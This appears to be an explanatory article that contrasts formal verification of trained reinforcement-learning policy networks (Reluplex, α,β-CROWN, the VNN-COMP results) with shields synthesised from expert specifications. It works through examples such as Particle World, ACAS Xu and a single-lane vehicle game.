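# Verifying a trained policy or shielding it: two ways to separate safety from training

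## What it means to separate safety from training

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward for what follows, and changes to collect more reward next time. Researchers have trained game players, robots and vehicle controllers this way. But a trained controller can pass every test its developers run and still act dangerously on other inputs. Two families of methods address this problem without relying on the training. Formal verification checks the finished controller mathematically against a written rule. Shielding adds a separate component, called a shield, that blocks or replaces any action that would break the rule. A rival view is that safety belongs inside the training itself.

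### How training produces a policy

The textbook model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, for instance a robot's position and its distance from the nearest walls. The program, which the field calls the agent, picks an action a. It receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends on the present state and action and not on anything earlier. A policy π is the rule that turns states into actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

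J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over everything left to chance.

In current work the policy is usually a neural network, called a policy network. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses one small enough to describe completely. Its agent moves around Particle World, a flat simulated arena, and has to reach a target without hitting anything. The network has eight inputs, which are the distance to the closest obstacle in each of four directions, the agent's two coordinates and the target's two. It has four outputs, one per direction. The agent moves in the direction with the largest output, and the size of that output sets the length of the step. Between the inputs and outputs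 are two layers of 16 ReLU units each. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

That makes 484 adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them to increase J. Walls enter training only through the reward, which is +5 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision. Either event ends the episode.

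### Why a high average leaves single inputs open

Suppose a safe route to the target takes 50 steps, while a shortcut takes 40 but ends in a collision one time in a hundred. With those rewards and the discount factor of 0.995 that Corsi and colleagues used, the safe route is worth 5 × 0.995⁵⁰, or about 3.89. The shortcut is worth about 4.04 even after the penalty, so the best policy takes it. Raising the penalty from 1 to 25 makes the safe route better, but a shortcut with a one-in-a-thousand risk would still be worth more, at about 4.07. For any finite penalty, the best policy will accept a collision risk that is small enough in exchange for a faster route. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that folding costs into the reward takes careful tuning of the weights and does not guarantee that the policy respects the constraint.

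The usual fix is to put a separate limit on unsafe behaviour. In a constrained Markov decision process, each action also has a cost, say 1 for entering a failure state and 0 otherwise. Training maximises J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, where J_c is the expected discounted sum of costs and d is the limit. With this choice of cost, J_c is essentially the discounted probability of failure. If d is 0.01, a policy that always drives into the wall in a particular situation still satisfies the constraint, provided that situation arises in no more than one episode in a hundred.

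For some tasks, it is not enough to limit an average. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface, because a single lapse fails the task permanently. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) makes a similar distinction, limiting things like energy use over the whole run and accidents at every step. However, its formula for the per-step limit still bounds an expected cost given the state. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that designers who want a constraint to hold at every step often enforce it from outside the learner, with a shield or a similar mechanism.

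A more basic gap remains whatever the penalty or budget. An expectation weights each state by how often the policy reaches it, and training estimates that expectation from the states the agent has visited. A state the agent never visited contributes nothing to the estimate. The network still outputs an action there, because it outputs one for any eight numbers, but that action depends on how training on other states happened to set the 484 weights.

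In an early example, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote 42 properties describing safe behaviour in 31 Atari games and checked the best agents available in 2021 against them. The agents violated most of the properties.

### What a clean test record shows

The natural response is to test the policy before using it. Suppose it completes 100 independent trials without a collision. If its true collision rate per trial is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 0.0295, so the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is still roughly 3%.

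The bound on the collision rate shrinks roughly as 3/n, where n is the number of collision-free trials. Lowering it to one collision in ten thousand runs takes about 30,000 such trials, and one in a million takes about three million. If a collision occurs, the tester needs more trials to reach the same bound.

Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks. The five best agents in Particle World had no collisions in 100 random trials, but formal verification then found unsafe inputs for all five. The paper also reports collision figures of between 0.21% and 0.62% for the same five policies without a shield. If those are rates per trial, the clean record is not surprising, because even a policy with a 0.62% collision rate would complete 100 trials without a collision more often than not.

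More trials would give a better estimate of the failure rate, but only for the conditions in which the trials took place. The bound assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use and that nobody picked the policy because it did well in those same trials. If the robot is moved to a building with narrower corridors, the bound no longer applies. It applies still less if someone is searching for inputs that make the policy fail.

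### Writing down what must not happen

Any stronger claim requires a specification, which is a precise statement, written by people, of what the system must never do or must always do. The simplest form pairs a condition P on the input with a forbidden output Q. A network N violates the specification if there is any input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold, and such an x is called a counterexample. Because Q describes the bad behaviour, an exhaustive search that finds no counterexample shows that the network meets the specification.

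In Particle World, the specification forbids a step to the right when "right" has the largest output and the step's length, which is that output times 0.055, exceeds the measured distance to the obstacle on the right. Three more lines cover the other directions. For example, if "up" has the largest output, at 0.8, the step is 0.044 long, so the specification forbids it whenever the obstacle above is nearer than that.

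The input condition, P, can also be narrow. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. P covers the robot's sensor reading and every reading that bounded noise could turn it into. The forbidden output is any that ranks "forward" above both "left" and "right".

Both examples concern one decision at a time. Many requirements cover whole runs, and researchers mostly express these in linear temporal logic. It adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "implies": □ (also written G) for "always", ◇ (or F) for "eventually", ○ (or X) for "at the next step" and U for "until". For example, □¬COLLIDE means "always not collide". Operators can be nested. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026)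 describes an office robot that must keep returning to two offices forever (□◇O₁ and □◇O₂), stay out of the conference room while it is occupied (□(C_busy ⇒ ¬C)), and eventually visit the break room (◇B).

The conference-room rule differs in kind from the other two. Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalized the distinction in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a property as a set of infinite runs. In a safety property, every run outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into the set, so one can see at some point in the run that the bad thing has happened. In a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation in the set, so the good thing can always still happen. They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

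Safety properties can be more than bans on certain states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) mentions a water tank whose level must never fall below one litre, and also a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens. A requirement is a safety property if any violation shows up after finitely many steps. The requirement that a robot eventually visit the break room, ◇B, is not one, because the robot could still go there after any finite wait. Adding a deadline of 200 steps makes it a safety property, because any violation is clear by step 200.

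For this reason, shields mostly enforce safety properties, and Corsi and colleagues build theirs only for these. But a robot that never moves satisfies □¬COLLIDE. The specification only prevents collisions with walls, so the robot still needs the reward to learn to go anywhere useful.

### What a guarantee ranges over

People use "guarantee" for results of very different strength. Formal verification covers every input in the stated set. If the method is sound, meaning that it never declares something safe when it is not, a positive result has no exceptions inside that set. Probabilistic methods bound, with a stated confidence, how likely an unsafe action is or what share of the inputs leads to one. They scale to bigger networks, as Marzari and colleagues point out, but their sampling can miss a bad input. An empirical result describes what happened in a particular set of runs. The 3% figure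 above is a small probabilistic guarantee derived from an empirical result, and it depends on assumptions about the trials.

Manganaris and colleagues use the term falsification for searching for counterexamples without covering the whole set of inputs. A single counterexample proves the policy unsafe, but failing to find one after a thousand tries proves nothing about the inputs not yet tried.

A guarantee for all inputs covers only the specification, which may fall short of what people care about. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge this for their second task, Mapless Navigation, in which a simulated robot drives and turns freely. Its lidar, a laser distance sensor, gives seven readings spaced 30 degrees apart, so the robot may satisfy the whole specification and still hit an obstacle that sits between two beams.

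### Two families and a dissent

Corsi and colleagues identify two families of methods, which they distinguish from training-based methods as "decoupling the safety requirements from the training procedure". One family analyses the function that the network computes, and the other integrates expert knowledge into the policy. The paper describes formal verification and shielding as the most promising examples.

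Verification checks whether a trained policy meets a safety specification before deployment, without changing the policy. If the check fails, it usually produces a counterexample, and the developers decide how to respond. A shield runs alongside the policy, checks each proposed action in the current state, and replaces any action the specification doesn't allow. The policy itself may be as flawed as before, so the guarantee applies to the policy and shield together.

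Before that idea was applied to learned policies, *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed it for hardware designs too complex to verify. Its example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller might depend on sensors, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather, which could make verifying it hopeless. But only a few rules are critical: the two lights must never both be green, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red before the green switches from one road to the other. A small circuit behind the controller can enforce these rules whatever the controller does, correcting its output only when necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the scheme to reinforcement learning and saw it as cleanly separating safety from the pursuit of reward.

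Safety can be separate from training and still apply during it. Alshiekh and colleagues let the shield act while the agent is still learning, so that exploration is safe too. Safety and training remain separate because the assurance of safety does not depend on the learning having gone well.

Verification and shielding both rely on expert knowledge, and both can involve formal analysis. Experts write P and Q for the verifier, decide which inputs matter, and supply constants such as the 0.055 in the Particle World rule. If they forget the obstacle between the beams, even a flawless proof will not account for it. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield by solving a mathematical game based on a specification and a simplified model of the environment. Verification uses expert knowledge to define what to check about the network, while shielding uses it to change what the system does.

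The opposing view is that safety should be part of what the policy learns. Zhao and colleagues survey methods that aim to make the trained policy respect a limit in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues this work by including the requirement in the optimisation problem for every time step. Some of the methods Zhao and colleagues list have proofs, so Corsi and colleagues go a little too far in calling training-based methods heuristic and unable to guarantee correctness. But the proofs rely on assumptions such as a safe starting policy and dynamics that do not change abruptly.

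Much of the disagreement is about which assumptions are easier to accept. A proof about single decisions may not hold in the closed loop, where policy and environment act on each other over many steps. A shield needs an environment model, and if that model is too cautious, the shield will block safe actions. Training requires fewer assumptions to be specified in advance, but it gives less certainty about the result. Network size is also a concern. The Particle World network has 32 hidden units, and Corsi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was not clear how to verify a large language model.

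## The case for verifying the trained network

Once training stops, a policy network is a fixed function. The 484 numbers in the Particle World policy no longer change, and an engineer can analyse what they compute without knowing how training produced them. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues relied on this in 2017 when they built Reluplex, a program that searches a network for violations of a written specification. Katz has since applied verification to reinforcement learning with Guy Amir, and so have Luca Marzari and Enrico Marchesini. They want to find faults before the robot leaves the laboratory.

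Because the check takes place before deployment, it can run for hours on a large computer without slowing the robot. A policy that passes is deployed unchanged, with no override that might reduce its performance. Marzari and colleagues also point out that one proof covers a whole region of states. This is useful for a robot with noisy sensors, where readings may fall anywhere within some range even though nobody is trying to fool the policy.

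A proof applies to one set of weights, so developers who retrain the policy have to repeat the check. They also can't count on finding a policy that passes, even if they train many. Corsi and colleagues analysed hundreds of policies with near-perfect test records and found none that was safe everywhere.

### The verification problem

If P is the condition on the input and Q is the forbidden output, the verifier must determine whether any input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). The tools return "sat" (satisfiable) if such an input exists, which means the network can produce the forbidden output, and "unsat" if none exists.

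A network with one input is enough to show how they work. Suppose an obstacle stands straight ahead of a robot, and x is a scaled sensor reading that can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The network gives one score to turning and another to driving forward. Let m be the turning score minus the forward score, and suppose that

m = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.2.

P is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. Q is m ≤ 0, which means that driving forward scores at least as high as turning.

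Each ReLU has two cases: researchers call it active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Once the case of every ReLU is fixed, the network is just a linear formula. Checking a linear formula against linear conditions is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Two ReLUs give four combinations, but one is impossible here, because x cannot be below 0 and above 0.5 at once. The remaining three cover the whole range:

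- For x up to 0, both ReLUs are inactive and m = 0.2.
- For x between 0 and 0.5, only the first is active and m = x + 0.2.
- For x above 0.5, both are active and m = x − (x − 0.5) + 0.2 = 0.7.

So m never falls below 0.2, and the robot always turns.

The same procedure works for any ReLU network if P and Q are linear, but each extra ReLU doubles the number of combinations. The Particle World network has 32 ReLUs, so it has about 4.3 billion combinations. A network with 300 ReLUs has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations are impossible, like the fourth one above, and a good verifier rules them out in large groups without checking each one.

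### Why the worst case is exponential

Katz and his co-workers proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. Part of the proof is easy, because one run of the network is enough to check a proposed counterexample. The harder part is showing that verification is at least as difficult as 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is true.

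A small ReLU network can encode such a formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, a hidden unit computes ReLU(B − A − C), which is 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. Every other clause gets a similar unit, and the output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of these units, so y₁ reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Fractional inputs such as 0.5 could make y₁ equal 1 even when the formula has no solution, so each variable gets two more units, which together compute ReLU(A) − 2·ReLU(A − 0.5) for variable A. This expression is 0 when A is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A second output, y₂, is its sum over all the variables. An input with every variable between 0 and 1 that gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 then exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that could quickly check any network for such an input could therefore solve any 3-SAT formula quickly, which is impossible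 unless P = NP.

This result, which opponents of verification often cite, rules out a method that always finishes quickly, but it is less informative about any particular network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark by Edoardo Manino that turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks, half of them with a solution and half without. The largest formulas have 100 variables. Random formulas of this size are not especially hard for a modern 3-SAT solver, so the benchmark is far from the worst case, but their networks have at least 300 ReLUs, and no tool could check 2³⁰⁰ combinations one at a time. Three of the seven competing tools solved all 100 instances, and a fourth solved 59.

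### Searching for a violation

Reluplex and its successor, Marabou, are satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, programs that combine logical case analysis with arithmetic. The name Reluplex comes from ReLU and the simplex method, a classic procedure for linear programs.

Reluplex begins by ignoring most of what the ReLUs do, requiring only that their outputs, a and b in the example, are not negative. It then looks for values that make m = a − b + 0.2 zero or less. It might find x = 0, a = 0 and b = 0.2. These values satisfy all the linear conditions, but b should be ReLU(−0.5), which is 0. Setting b to 0 repairs the ReLU, but now m is 0.2 and there is no violation. The solver then looks for other values, repairs those, and repeats the process.

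When the same ReLU has needed too many repairs, the solver splits the problem in two. If the second ReLU is inactive, then b = 0 and m = a + 0.2, which is always positive. If it is active, x is at least 0.5, so the first ReLU must also be active and m = 0.7. Neither case allows a violation, so the solver has proved that the robot always turns. Splitting only when necessary can save a great many cases on a large network.

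Corsi and colleagues describe Marabou as sound and complete. A complete method always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. NeuralSAT, a newer tool from George Mason University, adds a technique from logic solvers called conflict-driven clause learning. When a combination of ReLU cases leads to a contradiction, the tool records the reason and avoids other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

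### Bounding the output

The other main approach computes limits on the output for all inputs at once. The crudest version passes intervals through the network. In the example, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. So m lies between 0 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3 and 1 − 0 + 0.2 = 1.2. A positive lower limit would complete the proof, but this interval includes both safe and unsafe values, so the result is inconclusive.

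The interval is too wide because the calculation treats the two ReLUs as unrelated. To reach −0.3, the first would have to output 0, which needs x ≤ 0, while the second output 0.5, which needs x = 1. Better methods keep track of x by replacing each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 0.5) never rises above 0.25(x + 1), and ReLU(x) never falls below αx for any slope α between 0 and 1. Putting these together gives

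m ≥ αx − 0.25(x + 1) + 0.2 = (α − 0.25)x − 0.05.

The best choice is α = 0.25, which gives m ≥ −0.05 for every x. This is much better than −0.3 but still not a proof. α,β-CROWN, a tool developed by a group of universities led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, chooses these slopes by gradient ascent. The α in its name refers to the slopes.

Splitting the range closes the gap, and combining splitting with bounding is called branch and bound. Suppose we cut the range at x = 0.5. On the left half the second ReLU outputs 0, so even plain intervals give m ≥ 0.2. On the right half the first ReLU outputs at least 0.5 and the second at most 0.5, so again m ≥ 0.2. Both lower limits are positive, which proves that the robot turns for every reading in the range.

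With −0.1 in place of 0.2, no amount of splitting would produce a proof, because x = 0 would be a counterexample. The margin m there would be −0.1, so the robot would drive at the obstacle. Several tools first search for counterexamples, by sampling or following gradients, and try to prove safety only if they find none.

A real policy has too many inputs for a verifier to cut each range finely, so verifiers for larger networks usually split on ReLUs instead, taking the active and inactive cases separately. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to an efficient way of using these case assumptions to tighten the bounds. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, also uses the bounds to discard parts of the input range. In the example, the formula above proves m positive for every x below −0.2 when α = 0, and for every x above about 0.07 when α = 1. On the short stretch between them, the second ReLU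 is always inactive, so m ≥ 0.2 and the proof is complete without any split. Kaulen and colleagues report that clipping cut both problem size and running time by more than half on one set of control problems.

Computing bounds without splitting is sound but not complete. Splitting on ReLUs makes the method complete for ReLU networks if it runs long enough, because the number of cases is finite. In their comparison, Marzari and colleagues call α,β-CROWN complete only under that condition. In practice, a tool times out long before it has checked every case, and the user gets no answer.

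### The aircraft networks

The Reluplex team tested their solver on ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system consists of 45 networks, each with 300 hidden neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five inputs that describe the two aircraft, including their speeds and the distance between them. It then scores five possible advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

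The specification consists of ten properties, each about a single decision. One is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks.

In 2017 Reluplex proved some of the properties and found counterexamples to others. The original checks took from seconds to days, according to Kaulen and colleagues, and some never finished. For the 2025 competition the organisers allowed 116 seconds per check. Three tools settled all 186 checks, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. One of them, nnenum, did so without a graphics processor. The technique has since reached commercial software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows engineers how to run the same kind of check in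 a product released in 2026.

These proofs cover one advisory at a time, not a whole encounter between two aircraft.

### How large a network the tools can handle

So many tools now do well on ACAS Xu that it is a poor test of their limits. Marzari and colleagues compared tools on an ACAS Xu property and on reinforcement-learning policies, including controllers for balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft and bringing an aircraft back into formation. All were fully connected ReLU networks, and the specification required the chosen action to stay the same under bounded sensor noise. Many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu but differed more on the learned policies, where bound propagation's advantage over the exact solvers grew with the number of checks. α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled best. The survey still recommends solver-based search for debugging, when developers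 want concrete counterexamples.

The widest comparison comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and 3,373 instances in the main track. An instance is one network with one specification and a time limit. The tool α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances (94%), proving that the specification held in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

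A newcomer called Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 instances solved. Two people at Stony Brook University made it in two months by having the AI system Claude Code write the program. It finished well ahead of tools that research groups had been developing for years, so building a competitive verifier evidently takes much less work than it used to. A good part of the competition is also fairly easy, since a deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple solved 46% of the instances using a gradient search for counterexamples and bound propagation, without branching.

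Results for individual benchmarks give a better idea of what makes a network hard to verify. Kaulen and colleagues give these figures for α,β-CROWN in 2025:

| Networks | Adjustable numbers per network | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | about 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | about 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
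| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Size alone evidently doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is roughly two thousand times as large as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every instance. However, there were only 18 VGG16 instances, and some let just a single pixel vary. When the input barely changes, most ReLUs stay in the same case throughout, so there is little to split. The transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks also exclude instances that a simple method could already prove, so those two rates understate how well the tools would do on a random sample.

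The difficulty of verifying a robot policy depends at least as much on how many inputs vary, and how far, as on the size of the network. Particle World has only eight inputs, but a specification that covers the whole arena lets all of them vary over their full range. A specification that covers only sensor noise around a single reading is far easier to verify.

More computing time helps only up to a point. Konstantin Kaulen tested six image classifiers trained to be robust and easier to verify, giving the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks. It ran out of time on 2,994. In one pair of networks that differed in width, the wider one timed out more than twice as often, 14% against 7%.

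### When the verifier is wrong

A program that implements a sound method may still have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Ladner and colleagues still count 94 wrong answers for NeuralSAT in 2026, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These counts include cases where a tool reported a violation without supplying a valid counterexample. A new tool, Agate, had 955 wrong answers, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

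False proofs are the serious kind of error, and they are hard to spot because an "unsat" result without a checkable proof has to be taken on trust, whereas a counterexample can be checked by running the network once. The α,β-CROWN team therefore designed a benchmark of networks with hidden counterexamples. All 50 of its instances in 2025 were unsafe, but NeuralSAT classified 12 as safe and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, classified 18 as safe. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though it had the advantage that its own team designed the benchmark.

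Rounding adds to the problem because most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while a real computer rounds at every step. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the specification on one machine but not on another. In the 2025 CIFAR-100 benchmark, the tool NNV got credit for proving 190 of the 200 instances safe, while α,β-CROWN got credit for counterexamples to 29. These results conflict, since they add up to more than 200. When the organisers allowed for a rounding error of one millionth in checking counterexamples, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong.

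These errors weaken the claim that verification gives certainty, but developers can reduce the risk by running two unrelated verifiers and requiring a margin well above any rounding error. Some verifiers can also write out a proof that a much simpler program can check, and the competition's organisers hope eventually to require this of every competitor.

### What the answer leaves out

Corsi and colleagues complain that even when a verifier correctly reports that a policy is unsafe, it is unclear what practitioners should do, since the tool offers no alternative action. A plain "unsafe" also doesn't distinguish a policy that fails on one strange input from one that fails on half of all inputs.

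Verification partly answers this complaint because the counterexample is an actual state, which developers can examine to decide whether it could occur in practice, and they can add similar states to the training. Bound propagation gives a number as well as a verdict. In the example, a lower limit of 0.2 on m shows how much room there is before the robot would choose wrongly. Some tools can map the whole set of unsafe inputs, which is even harder than finding one. But none of this gives the robot a better action to take when it meets an unsafe input, and training on a counterexample may create new faults elsewhere.

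Verification is no longer limited to networks with piecewise-linear activation functions. Reluplex needs them for its case analysis, but α,β-CROWN also computes bounds for smooth functions such as tanh and sigmoid. A ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split, whereas a piece of a tanh curve is still curved however short it is. Repeated splitting therefore tightens the bounds for smooth functions and will eventually prove any property that holds with some margin, but it is not guaranteed to finish after finitely many cases.

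Policies with memory pose a more serious difficulty. A recurrent policy carries a list of numbers, its hidden state h, from one step to the next so that it can act on things it saw earlier. Its action depends on both h and the current observation o. Marzari and colleagues argue that verification must therefore check whether some real history could produce a hidden state for which the policy acts unsafely at the current step.

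It is hard to determine which hidden states a real history could produce. For example, a robot's hidden state might record which doors it has passed, but many combinations of numbers in that state correspond to no route through any building. If the verifier includes these combinations, it may report a violation that could never happen. To exclude them, it must work out which hidden states are reachable, which depends on both the policy and the environment.

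Existing methods for verifying recurrent policies have limitations. The usual method unrolls the network for a fixed number of steps and treats the result as one large network without memory. This can test the effect of noise on the inputs, but not the effect of uncertainty about what the robot remembers. Some researchers replace the recurrent network with a finite-state machine, and others assume that they know exactly how the environment behaves. Both approaches scale badly, and Marzari and colleagues list recurrent policies among the main open problems. This is a large gap because many robots cannot see everything they need at once.

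### Settling for a probability

When a full proof takes too long, developers can use a probabilistic verifier, which gives only an estimate over the region that P describes.

The simplest version is sampling. If 3,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random from the region all give safe actions, then with 95% confidence unsafe inputs make up less than about 0.1% of the region. The arithmetic is the same as for collision-free trials, but here the tester chooses the region and needs only one run of the network per sample, with no robot or simulator. The number of samples needed does not depend on how many ReLUs the network has, so these methods can handle networks that are too large for an exact verifier.

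Other methods combine sampling or probability theory with the bounds described above. Early ones such as PROVEN and randomized smoothing, both from 2019, depended on restrictive assumptions about the noise or dealt mainly with classifiers. PT-LiRPA, which Marzari helped to develop, uses linear bounds to calculate a limit on the probability of an unsafe action without assuming a particular kind of noise. NNV offers conformal prediction as an option, which uses sample runs to calculate a range that should contain the network's output with a stated probability. NNV's developers say this method scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

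Such a result can leave a substantial risk even when the unsafe share is small. In Particle World, which has eight inputs, an unsafe share of 0.1% could be a single block that spans 42% of the range of every input, because 0.42 to the eighth power is about 0.001. A robot that entered that block might stay there for many steps. The policy may also visit the unsafe part far more often than 0.1% of the time, because the share is calculated for inputs drawn evenly from the region.

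The 2025 competition showed how often a careful search can miss violations. The tool SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports "unsat" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. On the sentence classifiers, SobolBox received credit for declaring 795 of the 1,080 instances safe. α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples to 647, which leaves at most 433 that could be safe. At least 362 of SobolBox's verdicts therefore conflict with a counterexample that the organisers accepted, though many of these counterexamples may be so close to the limit that rounding determines whether they count as violations. These results don't measure the reliability of PT-LiRPA, which calculates a probability, as SobolBox does not.

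## The case for shields built from expert knowledge

A larger network, or one with a memory, is harder to verify but no harder to shield, because the people who build the shield never look inside the network. Roderick Bloem and Bettina Könighofer of Graz University of Technology have argued for shields since 2015, and Ufuk Topcu of the University of Texas at Austin and Nils Jansen later joined them. In their view, the network can be any size, and can even be faulty, as long as engineers can prove the correctness of a small component placed between it and its environment.

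Developers can also keep the same shield when they change the reward or replace the network, whereas they have to verify a network again after retraining it. They do have to rebuild the shield if the specification or the environment changes. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* that one shield can serve several versions of a policy, and that building it requires no access to the network's internals. Guy Katz, who co-wrote the paper, also helped create Reluplex, so the two approaches share at least one researcher.

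### From chip design to learning agents

Bloem and colleagues designed their shields for hardware too complex for model checking, which checks a finished design against its specification. Reactive synthesis, an alternative, automatically generates a correct design from a complete specification. But it often failed on complex designs too, and writing a complete specification can be as hard as building the design. A shield requires specifying only the few critical rules. It works with any design, including one bought from another company without its source code, and a safety authority would need to certify only the shield.

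They tested one on a version of the traffic-light controller with two deliberate bugs. In rare situations, the controller switched the green light straight from the farm road to the highway. When an emergency vehicle approached, the controller turned only the highway light red. In a 15-step run, the shield changed the output twice, once for each bug, and showed red on both roads each time. The group's tool built this shield, which had 41 logic gates and five one-bit memory cells, in a fraction of a second. The tool could also pass a finished shield to a separate model checker for a second check.

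The traffic-light shield needs no model of the traffic because its rules cover only the emergency signal and the lights, and the shield sets the lights itself. A robot's rules concern things it controls less directly, such as its distance from a wall. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore added an environment model, a simplified description of how actions change the world. The model can be inexact as long as it includes everything the real environment might do that bears on the rules.

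Their test on the Atari game Seaquest shows how much a shield can leave out. The player steers a submarine, picks up divers and shoots or dodges other objects. The policy was a deep network that learned from raw screen images. The shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board, which it read from the game's simulator. It enforced two rules: surface before the oxygen runs out, and don't surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers. The shielded agent broke neither rule and scored about as well as the unshielded one. However, the rules didn't cover the other objects, so the shield didn't protect against hitting them.

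### Building a shield step by step

A vehicle on a single-lane road is an example simple enough to work through completely. There are d free cells between the vehicle and an obstacle, and its speed v is 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step it lowers its speed by 1, keeps it or raises it by 1, within those limits. It then moves as many cells as its new speed. If it moves at all, a gust of wind may push it one cell further. The specification is that it never hits the obstacle.

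The designers treat this as a game between two players. The vehicle picks its new speed, and then the environment picks gust or no gust. They assume the environment always makes the worse choice for the vehicle. This worst-case assumption covers every possible pattern of gusts without requiring any probabilities.

The computation works backwards from the crashes to find the dangerous states, which are those from which the environment can force a crash whatever the vehicle does.

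- Round 1 adds the states in which every choice of speed could cause a crash immediately. At v = 2 the gentlest choice is to brake to 1, which moves the vehicle one or two cells, so d = 0 and d = 1 are dangerous. At v = 3, braking to 2 moves it two or three cells, so d = 0, 1 and 2 are dangerous.
- Round 2 adds the states in which every choice could lead to a crash or to a state from round 1. At v = 3 and d = 4, braking to 2 with a gust leaves the vehicle at v = 2 with one free cell. That is dangerous, so this state is too, and so is v = 3 with d = 3.
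- Round 3 adds nothing. At v = 3 and d = 5, for example, braking leaves at least two free cells at v = 2, and the vehicle can still stop.

Further rounds would change nothing either, so the computation has reached a fixpoint. Seven states are dangerous, and all the others form the safe set, also called the winning region. The vehicle is safe at any distance at speeds 0 and 1, but it needs d ≥ 2 at speed 2 and d ≥ 5 at speed 3.

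The shield allows an action only if every possible result lies in the safe set. This gives a simple rule for each new speed:

| New speed | Most cells it may move | Free cells it needs afterwards | Allowed when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | always |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | d ≥ 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | d ≥ 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | d ≥ 9 |

Suppose the vehicle is at v = 1 with d = 3, and the policy's proposed action is to accelerate. The vehicle would then move two or three cells at speed 2, and it has three free, so it could not crash on this step. But it would still be travelling at speed 2, with one free cell left, or none if there was a gust. With none left, it would crash even if it braked, because it would still move at least one cell. The shield therefore has to block the acceleration, which a check that looked only one step ahead would have allowed.

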